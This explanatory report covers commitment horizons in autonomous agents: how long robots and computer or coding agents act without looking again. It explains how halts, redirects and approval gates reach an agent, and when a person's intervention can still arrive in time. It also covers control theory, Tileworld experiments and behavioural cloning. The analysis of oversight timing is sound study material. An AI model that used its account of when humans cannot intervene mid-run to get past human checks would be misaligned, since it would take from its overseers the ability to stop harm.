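# Commitment horizons and the window for human intervention in autonomous agents

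## What is a commitment horizon, and when can a person still step in?

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that pursues a goal by acting repeatedly on its surroundings, without a person choosing each action. It works in a loop of observing (through a camera image, a screenshot or the output of a command), deciding what to do, and acting. Many agents take several actions on each pass through the loop. A robot arm may make ten small movements based on one camera image, and an assistant that operates a computer may click, type and press Enter before it takes another screenshot. An agent's *commitment horizon* is how many actions it takes, or how long it acts, before it observes and decides again. The computer assistant in this example has a commitment horizon of three actions.

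A long horizon saves time and computation, but it also lets the agent continue a plan that has already gone wrong. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them back. A model chose four moves at once: left, left, left, up. It had miscounted the pushes, and the third move drove a box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. On the same puzzle, a model that could vary its horizon checked the board again right after the one risky push, took the safe moves in longer runs, and finished in four decisions.

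The time an agent spends acting without looking is easy to confuse with the time during which a person watching it can't step in. The first depends on the agent, while the second depends on the software and hardware that carry out its actions. For example, a robot that uses no new camera image for a whole second can still have a working emergency stop.

### Terms

Researchers use several names for the commitment horizon. Li, Yang and their co-authors call it "execution depth", most robotics papers call it "execution horizon", and *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) uses "open-loop commitment window". It differs from the *prediction horizon*, which is the number of future actions the agent plans at once. If a robot plans 25 movements, executes the first 10, then discards the other 15 and plans again, its prediction horizon is 25 and its commitment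 horizon is 10.

The robot plans actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}$ from its observation at step $t$ and executes only the first $s$ of them, with $1 \le s \le H$. The next observation comes at step $t+s$, so the last executed action is based on an observation at least $s-1$ steps old, and older still if planning took time. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They varied the two lengths separately, changing $H$ in training and $s$ while the robot was operating.

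An *action chunk* is a short sequence of actions, such as those 25 movements, that a robot policy (the learned program that picks the movements) predicts together from one observation. The software counterpart is a *batch*, which is several actions or tool calls that a model issues in one decision, as a list or as a program. A tool call is a request from the model that other software run some function, such as a search or a payment. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the batch clicks a search field and types "penguin". In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of training environments for agents that use computers, the actions in a batch run in order with no screenshots in between.

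Within a chunk or batch, the agent acts *open-loop*, without using new observations, like a person crossing a familiar room in the dark. It acts *closed-loop* when it bases each action on a fresh observation. The *boundary* is the moment between two runs of actions when the agent observes and decides again. In the computer example, this happens when the click and the typing are finished and the new screenshot arrives.

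An action is *stale* if the agent chose it from an observation that no longer matches the world. For example, a gripper makes a stale movement when it closes where the cup stood a second ago. This can happen even if the agent takes a new observation after every action. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed agents on desktop tasks and built a fast mode in which a screenshot could be taken before the application had reacted. In one run, the agent had just opened a "Save As" window, but the screenshot didn't show it.

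The *scaffold* is the software around the model that runs its actions, returns the results and passes on human messages. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a scaffold around the model Claude. A scaffold can contain an *approval gate*, a point where execution waits until a person or an automatic reviewer allows the next action. A payment, for instance, might stay pending until the user presses "allow". A *human check* is a scheduled point at which a person inspects the work so far, such as by looking at the changed files every half hour. Unlike at a gate, the agent may well keep working during a human check.

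### How long one commitment lasts

People use "committing" for anything from a brief movement of a robot arm to an afternoon of programming. The table compares five cases. The lengths it gives are examples and rough averages, and real cases vary widely.

| One commitment | Actions | Seconds | Does the model get new observations in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chunk (the part it executes) | 5–15 movements | 0.25–0.75 | No |
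| Batch of clicks | 2 or a few more | about 2–6 | No |
| Script of tool calls | about 20 calls | from a few to several hundred | No; only the running script uses the results |
| Approved multi-step plan | about 11 calls | about 260 | Yes, after nearly every call |
| Delegated run of an hour | about 150 calls | 3,600 | Yes, after nearly every call |

The robot figures come from a conveyor-belt task in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, where one trained version of the policy did best with runs of 5 movements and another with runs of 15. They are converted to seconds here at 20 movements a second. For clicks, Aggarwal and colleagues put the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot at 2 to 3 seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, pauses for 3 seconds after every action, so a batch of two takes about 6 seconds. These intervals are short for a human observer.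 One of the best agents in the *cua-speedrun* tests, GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting, took about 90 seconds on average to complete a whole desktop task.

In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes one script that looks up the expenses of 20 employees, replacing 20 separate exchanges with the model. How long the script runs depends almost entirely on the tools it calls. A single call may stay pending for about four minutes before it fails.

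Approved plans are harder to measure, and the closest thing with data is a single request to a coding agent. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and its OpenAI rival, Codex. A request led to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes on average, but the median request needed only 2 calls and one in ten needed 30 or more. The figure of 150 calls for an hour-long run is extrapolated from the average pace.

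Agents rarely worked for an hour without interruption at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median uninterrupted stretch in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, with only one in a thousand lasting longer than about 45 minutes. But people were handing over bigger jobs. By May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had made a request that would take a person more than an hour had reached 70.2%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. That figure reflects the size of the job rather than the agent's running time, since an agent may finish an hour of human work in a few minutes.

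The last column of the table matters most for what follows. In an approved plan or a delegated hour, the agent observes after nearly every call (Zhu and colleagues counted 1.2 calls per model decision), so its commitment horizon is still about one action, but its permission to act lasts much longer. The agent can check its own work more than a hundred times in an hour while its user does not check once. By contrast, the robot policy uses no new image for the half second it takes to carry out a chunk of actions, which is too short for a person to intervene.

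### Halts and redirects

A *halt* stops execution. A *redirect*, such as "use the other folder", changes the goal or the plan and needs a new decision by the agent. The executor (the part of the scaffold or the robot controller that runs the actions) can carry out a halt by itself in the middle of a run, and the model can be informed later. Only the model can turn a redirect into a new series of actions, so a redirect has to wait for a boundary unless someone creates one early by cutting the run short.

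According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a Claude Code user can press Esc to interrupt the agent's turn, or send a message that reaches Claude once the running tool calls have finished. Kiro, another coding agent, lets users combine the two. Its help page *Queue steering* explains that a new instruction normally waits for the next safe point in the work, but pressing Esc while it is waiting means "stop that and do this instead".

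An application can sometimes refuse an agent's actions without being able to redirect the agent. When Claude's script calls a tool that the developer's application runs, the script pauses until the application supplies a result. In a script of 20 such calls, the application can refuse any of them. But it can't give Claude new instructions during the script, because Anthropic's rules allow only tool results in the reply, and any text for the model causes an error. An instruction such as "Only the sales department, please" has to wait until the script ends. Withholding a result doesn't halt Claude either, because the pending call fails with a timeout error after about four minutes and Claude typically tries it again.

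A run can also include an approval gate. In *Programmatic Tool Calling*, OpenAI's equivalent feature, the approval rule on certain tools can pause a running program until the developer's side approves the call. However, OpenAI recommends that models make writes and other approval-sensitive calls directly, outside any program, so it stays clear who authorised what.

Even an immediate halt takes effect only after the executor finishes any operation it cannot split. According to GitHub's *Cancel and roll back*, if a user cancels while GitHub's coding agent Copilot is writing a file, the agent completes that write and drops only the changes still to come. A redirect can also reach an agent early without stopping anything. Claude Code has a key that moves running commands to the background and delivers the user's message at once, so the agent takes up the new plan while the old command keeps running.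 If the old command is harmful, the user still needs to halt it.

### The timing condition

The *intervention window* is the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented or undone. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, for agents that operate phones. In its example, a user has authorised a transfer of money, and the agent finds the recipient's number in a WhatsApp chat at step 2. At step 6 it selects somebody else, then presses Send at step 8 and Confirm at step 9. The window in this narrower sense opens at step 6, the first action that the user's request cannot explain, and closes at step 9, which commits the transfer. If the bank let customers recall a payment for ten minutes, the window in the wider sense would stay open ten minutes longer.

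Suppose now that the agent issues steps 6 to 9 as one batch. The whole window then falls inside a single commitment, and the agent gets no new look at the screen before the money leaves. The person may still get a chance, if the executor accepts a halt between Send and Confirm and the person is quick enough. With $W$ for the length of the window, "quick enough" means

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{effect}} < W.$$

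The person has to notice the wrong name, decide that it is wrong, and get a signal to the executor, and the signal has to take effect. The delays from these four steps add up, so a fast stop button helps little if the person looks at the screen only once a minute.

*PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, uses the same cut-off in its scoring, counting an intervention as late if it coincides with the harm or follows it. The benchmark also has a category for interventions that come too early and interrupt harmless work, so the start of the window matters as well as its end. The requirement that an intervention have an *effect* is stricter than it may look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of much larger disasters, notes that stopping one component may leave others running, and that late action may prevent further harm without reversing what has already spread.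 A late halt can therefore be useful even when it fails to prevent the harm that prompted it.

All this assumes that the executor acts on a signal as soon as it arrives. If the scaffold reads signals only at boundaries, the signal must also wait for the current run to end. If every run has length $L$ and the signal arrives at a random moment, the wait is between zero and $L$, and $L/2$ on average. If the four times add up to $T$, the signal is in time when the wait is shorter than $W - T$, which happens with probability $(W-T)/L$ as long as that fraction lies between 0 and 1.

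In this example with invented numbers, a person needs 9 seconds in total to step in, and the harm becomes final 30 seconds after its first sign. The agent is running a script of 20 calls that takes 60 seconds.

- With an immediate halt, the person is done after 9 seconds, with 21 to spare.
- If the scaffold reads the halt only at the end of the script, the halt is in time only when it arrives during the last 21 of the 60 seconds, which is 35% of cases.
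- If the agent works in runs of 5 calls, each run takes 15 seconds. The worst case is 9 + 15 = 24 seconds, and the halt is always in time.

With runs of 10 calls, the halt would succeed 70% of the time, and with runs of about 7 calls (21 seconds) or fewer, it would always succeed. The average wait is a poor guide to whether the halt will succeed. For the 60-second script, the halt succeeds about one time in three, although judging by the average wait of 30 seconds plus the person's 9, or 39 seconds in total, it would always come too late.

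Real runs vary in length, which makes the average wait longer than the half-run rule suggests, because a signal that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long run than in a short one. If runs of 10 and 50 seconds alternate, half the average run is 15 seconds, but the average wait is nearly 22. (In general, the average wait is the mean of $L^2$ divided by twice the mean of $L$.) Coding agents are an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the total time that tools were running. If a redirect arrives at a random moment while a tool is running and has to wait for the call to finish, it will usually be waiting for one of these long calls.

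The scaffold can change this wait without any change to the agent. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that its coding agent now receives user messages at the next opportunity, instead of after it has finished its whole turn. Users get through sooner, although the announcement describes no change in how many actions the model commits to at once.

The window for intervention also varies, probably more than anything else in the condition. An edit to a file with a saved earlier version may stay reversible for weeks, while an email to a customer can't be undone once it is sent. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of the actions were judged irreversible. Keeping the horizon short throughout a task would therefore guard mostly against actions that a person could undo later. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers both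 robots and computer-use agents, argues for a horizon that changes with the situation, longer for predictable motion through free space and shorter before an irreversible action.

Two questions remain. The first is what agents gain from long runs. If they gained nothing, every agent could observe after each action, and the wait for a boundary would nearly vanish. But *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which robots do worse with very short runs than with medium-length ones, and worse again with very long ones. The second question is whether shortening runs is the best way to let people intervene in time, or whether a halt that works mid-run, a gate before the few irreversible actions, or more time to undo actions would protect people as well with fewer drawbacks.

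## What decides how long an agent can act well without looking?

If the world always did what an agent expected, the agent could plan once and carry out the whole plan without looking. Looking helps because plans go wrong, and how soon they go wrong depends on the task. A parked car is still there after an hour, while a broom balanced on someone's palm falls within a second or two if nobody corrects it. Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and even their simplest models show why no single commitment horizon suits every task.

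### Planning far and committing briefly

Engineers often steer machinery and chemical plants by *receding-horizon control*, also known as model predictive control. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Use a model to predict the next $N$ steps, and find the $N$ actions with the lowest total predicted cost.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the others.
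4. Measure again, and plan another $N$ steps from there.

An agent may compute fifteen actions and execute only one, because working out the later actions helps it choose the first. A chess player likewise thinks several moves ahead, plays one, and waits for the reply. How far ahead to plan depends on how long an action's consequences take to show, but the number of planned actions to execute before looking again depends on how far the world may stray from the plan in that time. An agent can therefore combine a long prediction horizon with a commitment horizon of one.

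Grüne and Palma (2015), in *Robustness of Performance and Stability for Multistep and Updated Multistep MPC Schemes*, simulated a cart that has to keep a pendulum upright. The controller always planned 15 steps of 0.2 seconds and executed between 1 and 13 of them before it measured again. Executing 7 steps at a time instead of 1 cut the computing time by 86%. When nothing disturbed the cart, both settings scored 0.991 on an index where 1 means as good as the best possible controller.

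Then they shifted the cart by a small random amount at every step. The index over the first run was now 0.87 for runs of 1 step, 0.74 for runs of 7 and 0.61 for runs of 13. In later runs, with the pendulum already close to upright, long runs sometimes scored below zero, which means the system ended the run in a worse position than it started. The model and the plans were as good as before. The only change was the random shifts, which the controller could not respond to in the middle of a run.

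As a compromise between replanning everything and ignoring new measurements, Grüne and Palma tested a controller that measured at every step but recomputed only the rest of its current plan. With runs of 7 steps, this took about 30% less computing time than full replanning at each step and raised the index from 0.74 to 0.76. The gain was modest given how much more computing this took than ignoring new measurements, but they found that an approximate correction steered the cart almost identically with much less computing.

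### How errors grow during a blind run

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how surprises add up. Let $x(k)$ be the distance from the target at step $k$, and suppose that

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k).$$

Here $u(k)$ is the controller's action, $w(k)$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$, independent from step to step, and $a$ is the fraction of an error that remains after one step without correction. The controller measures $x(k)$ and chooses $u(k) = -a\,x(k)$, which cancels the error. It then acts without measuring again for the remaining $h-1$ steps of an $h$-step run. Since the expected error is zero, its best choice in those steps is to do nothing.

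Meanwhile the disturbances keep arriving. At the end of the run, the latest one counts in full, the one before it has been through the system once and counts $a$ times, the one before that $a^2$ times, and so on. The variance of the error is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}[x(k+h)] = \sigma^2 \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} a^{2i}.$$

The table gives this variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

| Steps in the run ($h$) | $a = 0.8$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
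|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 8 | 39.7 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 16 | 775 |

With $a = 0.8$, the system is stable because a fifth of any error disappears at each step. The variance never exceeds 2.8, however long the run, so a controller that can tolerate that much error never needs to look again. With $a = 1$, errors persist and accumulate steadily. With $a = 1.2$, the system is unstable, like the balanced broom, and each error grows by a fifth per step. All three systems do equally well in runs of one step, so a test with short runs wouldn't show which ones can run for long without looking.

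If the task tolerates a variance of 8, the agent can act without looking forever in the stable system, for 8 steps in the drifting one, and for only 4 in the unstable one. If the task tolerated ten times as much variance, the limit would rise to 80 steps in the drifting system but only to 9 in the unstable one. Reducing the noise has the same effect as raising the tolerance, so in an unstable task even a large improvement in the agent's precision adds very little time before it has to look again.

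Errors caused by mistakes in the agent's model grow in the same way. If the true $a$ is 1.2 but the model uses 1.1, the first correction reduces an initial error of 10 to 1, which then grows to 3.6 by the end of an eight-step run. In the stable system, where the true $a$ is 0.8, a model that uses 0.7 leaves an error of 0.2 at the end of the run.

Looking is worthwhile in an unstable system only if the agent can do something about what it sees. Grüne and Palma's analysis suggests that replanning helps most in systems that are both unstable and controllable, meaning that the controller's actions can still steer the state back. The scalar system is always controllable, and one look lets the agent correct all of its error. Sokoban isn't always controllable, because a stuck box can't be freed, so the agent should look before a risky push even if its errors up to that point have been small.

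### Looking when the error calls for it

The controllers so far look on a fixed schedule. *An Introduction to Event-triggered and Self-triggered Control* (Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada, 2012) describes two ways to look only when the system needs attention. In *event-triggered control*, a sensor keeps measuring the error and activates the controller when the error crosses a threshold. In *self-triggered control*, the controller calculates at each look when it must look next.

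In the drifting system, correcting the error when it reaches a threshold can work better than correcting it on a fixed schedule. Suppose random disturbances add a variance of 1 per second. If a controller corrects the error every 9 seconds, the expected squared error rises from 0 to 9 between corrections and averages 4.5. If it instead acts whenever the error reaches 3 in either direction, it still acts every 9 seconds on average, because random drift takes about $3^2$ seconds to get that far. But the average squared error is only 1.5, a third as large, because the controller waits longer when the error stays small and acts sooner when it grows quickly.

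Event triggering, however, requires constant monitoring. It saves money or time when measuring takes little of either and deciding takes a lot, and it guards only against errors that the sensor can detect. For example, a sensor that checks a gripper's position can't detect that the gripper is holding the wrong cup.

A self-triggered controller doesn't need this constant watching. Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways at random by about 1 centimetre per step. Its drift after $h$ steps is typically $\sqrt{h}$ centimetres, so with a safety margin of three times that, it can go 100 steps without looking when the nearest wall is 30 centimetres away, and 4 steps when the wall is 6 centimetres away. The horizon shrinks as the vehicle gets closer to the wall, with no sensor running between looks. But if someone puts a box in the vehicle's path at step 5 of a 100-step run, the vehicle will hit it, because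 its schedule covers only the disturbances its designers foresaw.

### Bold and cautious agents

In the scalar system, looking again carries no penalty. In practice, an agent has to stop and think, and the world may change while it does. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built to study this problem. A robot moves about a grid where holes appear and vanish unpredictably, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the grid. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think again would depend largely on the environment.

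Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent scores by reaching holes before they disappear. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every step. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long it took to make a plan.

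Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent their time on replanning that seldom altered anything. In a fast-changing world, bold agents kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and ignored new ones nearby, so cautious agents tended to do better. The longer it took to plan, the faster the world had to change before cautious agents had the advantage.

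A single trip shows why planning time matters so much. Suppose a hole is 10 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 12 units, while the cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if making a plan takes a tenth of a unit, the times are 10.1 and 11, so the cautious agent arrives less than one unit later and can change course whenever the hole moves or vanishes.

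Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that replanned when their target vanished or a nearer hole appeared, and these did better than bold agents that stuck to their plans regardless. This is event triggering applied to plans, and it shows that a bold agent can monitor its surroundings without spending time on reconsidering its plan until something relevant happens. *Robust Autonomy* proposes adjusting the length of the plan, with short, frequent plans in uncertain surroundings and long ones where a complex plan has a good chance of working.

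Numbers from a grid of vanishing holes can't be applied to other tasks, but the pattern explains why advice about horizons goes out of date. If a model becomes ten times faster or cheaper to run, a horizon that was sensible last year may now be too long, even for the same task.

### Moving and waiting

People choose their own commitment horizons when feedback is delayed. In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell began to study how an operator on Earth might control a mechanical hand on the Moon, with both images and commands arriving late. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, reported that the time a task takes under delay can sometimes be predicted from how people perform without one. In further experiments, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same strategy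 without instruction: they made a move, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and moved again.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black created a 3.5-second delay by running one videotape through two recorders about 26 inches apart. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole onto a peg in 360 trials, some with the delay and some without.

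All of them moved and waited, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, so the total time rose in a straight line with the number of waits. As a rough formula,

$$T \approx T_0 + n\,d,$$

where $T_0$ is the time without delay, $n$ the number of waits and $d$ the delay. A task that normally takes 6 seconds and needs 15 waits would take just under a minute.

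The students crossed open space in large, careless movements and made many small ones near the target, waiting after each. They shortened their commitments where an error mattered most. Black found that delay lengthened the final positioning more than any other part of the task. For the plate, the size of the hole made little difference to positioning time when there was no delay, but with the delay a tight fit took significantly longer. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only three students, who worked through a single television camera that gave them a poor sense of depth. But the strategy is well supported, since it appeared with different machines and in everyone Black tested, including the participants in the preliminary trials.

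A person can't prevent harm that happens within such a delay. Black puts the round trip for a signal between the Earth and the Moon by relay satellite at five to six seconds. If a tool starts to slip on the Moon, a command from Earth can't reach it for at least five seconds, even if the operator reacts instantly. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer, which would make limited decisions by itself while a person supervised it from Earth. Such a unit has a short commitment horizon because it can correct a slipping grip at once, without waiting for Earth, but the person still faces the same delay.

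### Dropping a plan halfway

In the cases so far, the agent or operator has mostly decided in advance when to look. Now suppose an agent can look at every step without penalty, but has chosen a course of action that takes many steps. Should it ever abandon that course partway through?

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) answered this question for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agent chooses among *options*, which are multi-step actions such as "go to the door". Each option has a set of states where it can start, a rule for choosing each step, and a condition for stopping. The agent chooses options using a policy $\mu$. When option $o$ is under way in state $s$, $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it finishes the option and then follows $\mu$. $V^\mu(s)$ is the total reward it can expect if it stops now and chooses again using $\mu$.

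Their *interruption theorem* concerns an agent that drops an option whenever $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$. Call its new behaviour $\mu'$. Then

$$V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

and the inequality is strict wherever the agent has some chance of reaching a point at which it interrupts. Interruption under this rule never lowers the expected reward.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt its current option and then returns to its old policy. If it doesn't interrupt, nothing changes. If it does, its expected reward is $V^\mu$ instead of the smaller $Q^\mu$. Either way, the expected reward is at least as high as before. The same argument applies to each later option, so the expected reward never falls as new behaviour replaces old, and in the limit the agent follows $\mu'$ throughout. The result holds even if the agent takes only some of the favourable chances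 to switch.

In one example, an agent crosses an area by heading for a series of landmarks. It reaches the goal in 600 steps if it walks all the way to each landmark, and in 474 if it can cut corners by turning towards the next landmark as soon as that is better. The best possible route takes 425. In another example, the agent pushes a mass along a line with one option that brings it to rest halfway and another that brings it to rest at the goal. If the agent finishes the first option before starting the second, the mass slows almost to a standstill in the middle and takes over 200 steps to reach the goal. Switching early reduces this to 121.

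An agent could even reconsider at every step. The options would still be useful, because working out the value of each choice takes much less computation when the agent plans in terms of landmarks. Receding-horizon control likewise uses long plans to guide short commitments. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step, an objective that suits tasks without a natural end.

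The theorem depends on accurate values, at least at the points where the agent switches. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good exits, each 10 steps away, and its estimates are so noisy that its preferred exit is random at each step. If it commits to either exit, it gets out in 10 steps. If it reconsiders at every step, it wanders back and forth and needs $10^2 = 100$ steps on average. When estimates are this poor, commitment protects the agent from switches that look like improvements but aren't.

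The theorem also assumes that looking and comparing take no time. In the landmark example, interruption saves 126 steps but requires a comparison at each of the remaining 474. If each comparison took as long as 0.3 of a step, an agent that interrupts as the theorem prescribes would take the equivalent of about 616 steps, longer than the roughly 602 for an agent that decides only at landmarks.

The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to a robot's action chunk or a batch of clicks. An agent following an option is committed to a subgoal, but it still chooses each step from the current state. In the middle of a chunk, an agent has no fresh observation to use in comparing $Q^\mu$ and $V^\mu$. It must either use extra resources to get one or choose a good chunk length beforehand, as the model that Li and colleagues trained does.

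## Why do robots carry out several actions before looking again?

In the models of the last section, an agent lost nothing by looking more often unless looking took time or its estimates were unreliable. Robots that learn by imitating people seem to be an exception. They often carry out half a second or more of movement from a single camera image, and many of them fail more often if they look after every movement. If this is unavoidable, making such a robot respond faster will make it less skilful, but a better design could make it both skilful and quick to respond if the problem comes from how people currently build and train these robots.

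### Two systems from 2023

Two systems made action chunks standard in robotics. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presented ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a method for controlling a pair of cheap robot arms. A person steers the arms through a task 50 times, which takes about ten minutes, and a neural network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. With ACT, the arms slotted a battery into place or opened a small condiment cup in 80 to 90% of attempts.

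In ACT's basic form, the robot observes, predicts its next $k$ movements (a chunk), executes them all and observes again. The motion can be jerky where one chunk meets the next, so Zhao and colleagues had the robot predict a new chunk at every step and average all its predictions for the current moment. Counting from the oldest prediction as number 0, prediction $i$ gets the weight $w_i = e^{-mi}$. With ten predictions and $m = 0.1$, the oldest counts for 15% of the movement and the newest for 6%, so the robot still acts mostly on earlier observations even though it observes at every step.

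Cheng Chi and colleagues published the other system, Diffusion Policy, the same year. It produces a chunk by refining random numbers in several rounds until they form a plausible movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) puts Diffusion Policy's commitment horizon at about half its prediction horizon, and a run can last between half a second and a second.

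Both teams found the pattern mentioned in the first section, in which medium-length runs do best. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Michael Zeng and colleagues plot success rate against commitment horizon and call the result a *success-horizon curve*, which is usually shaped like an upside-down U. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same shape when they tested π0.5, a large model that turns images and written instructions into movements, on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. But a version that predicted only 10 movements at a time usually did best when it executed all 10. The best run length therefore depends on how far ahead the policy plans.

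Wang and colleagues also offered a simple model of the curve. Suppose a task takes $N$ steps in runs of $s$ steps. Each switch to a new chunk does some fixed harm $c$, and within a run the robot drifts from what an expert would do by an amount $k s \log s$, which grows slightly faster than the length of the run. The total harm is

$$E(s) = \frac{N}{s}\,(c + k s \log s) = N\left(\frac{c}{s} + k \log s\right),$$

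which is smallest at $s = c/k$. If a switch does eight times as much harm as $k$, the best run is 8 steps long. The model takes for granted that switching to a fresh plan does harm. In the control problems of the last section, a fresh plan was an improvement, so the puzzle is why it should do any harm here.

Delay may be part of the reason, since a robot that stops to compute after every movement spends much of its time standing still. But Zeng and colleagues point out that most simulators stop the clock while the policy computes, and the upside-down U appears in those simulators too. Inconsistent plans may also be a reason. A robot that planned to pass above an obstacle may, at its next look, plan to pass below it, and if it switches often enough it hits the obstacle. This doesn't explain why the policy switches plans when the person it imitates would not. Most of the debate is about two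 deeper causes, compounding errors and missing memory.

### Compounding errors

Most of these robots learn by *behavioural cloning*, in which the policy learns to predict a demonstrator's action from the camera images at the time. The demonstrations cover only situations that a competent person got into. A small mistake can take the robot into an unfamiliar situation, where its next action is partly guesswork and may take it further off course. Researchers call this *compounding errors*. Zhao and colleagues argued that chunks reduce it because a robot that decides only once every $k$ steps has $k$ times fewer chances to make a wrong decision.

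Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) gave a more precise account in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Their central assumption is that the system is stable in open loop, meaning that if two copies of the robot start slightly apart and receive the same commands, they end up close together. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards the position the policy commands.

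The one-number system from the last section shows why looking less can then help. Suppose a deviation from the demonstrated path shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step if the policy ignores it, but the policy has learned the wrong response and pushes the robot further away by 0.3 times the deviation. If the policy looks at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.1 (0.8 + 0.3) each time and is 45 times as large after 40 steps.

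Now let the policy plan several actions at once. It wrongly predicts that its own response will shrink the deviation to 0.8 of its size at each step, so the pushes it plans also get smaller, at 0.3, 0.24, 0.19 and so on times the starting deviation. After a run of $n$ steps, the true deviation is

$$0.8^n\,(1 + 0.375\,n)$$

times what it was at the start. This is 1.1 for a run of 1 step, 0.94 for a run of 5 and 0.51 for a run of 10. In runs of 10, the deviation falls to 7% of its original size after 40 steps. The policy is equally wrong in both cases, but during a run it doesn't react to the results of its own mistakes, and the low-level controller has time to remove them.

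Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, in a stable system, if the robot carries out long enough runs of actions before looking again, its error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the policy's error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. If it looks again after every action, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The runs needn't be very long, and extra steps beyond the necessary length add little. The robot must execute the runs, because predicting ten actions and using only one doesn't give the same protection.

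They tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The demonstrator was a trained policy that always chose the same action in the same state, and the learner had full information about the state, so neither hidden information nor memory should have mattered. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly more actions before looking again raised success sharply, while the prediction horizon had only a passing effect. In a simulated running robot without the stabilising controller, executing actions in chunks led to very poor performance. This agrees with the last section, where errors in an unstable system grew fastest when left uncorrected.

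### Old observations without long runs

Chunking may help for some reason other than reducing the number of decisions, though. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies that decide at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as a policy without chunks, so the delay shouldn't help if chunking works by reducing the number of decisions.

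The table gives success rates in percent for two of their simulated tests. Libero-90 is a collection of 90 tasks, and the Tool Hang policies learned from human demonstrations this time. The figures for chunks and delays are for the best length they found.

| How the robot uses the policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at every step from the newest observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Executes chunks | 89.2 | 75.2 |
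| Decides at every step with a fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Decides at every step with a random delay | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an earlier observation comes from a time when the robot had made fewer mistakes, so it looks more like the training data. For robots with smooth, predictable dynamics, they proved that the loss of a policy without chunks can grow like $2^T$ over $T$ steps. With chunks or a delay of $k$ steps, the loss grows no faster than $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For a task of 20 steps and $k = 10$, the first expression is about a million and the second is 121.

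On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to an averaging effect. A policy that learns chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, and the errors in these predictions partly cancel over the course of a task. Choosing the delay at random at each step also uses all of these predictions, and it performed nearly as well as chunks. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each, random delays performed as well as chunks or better.

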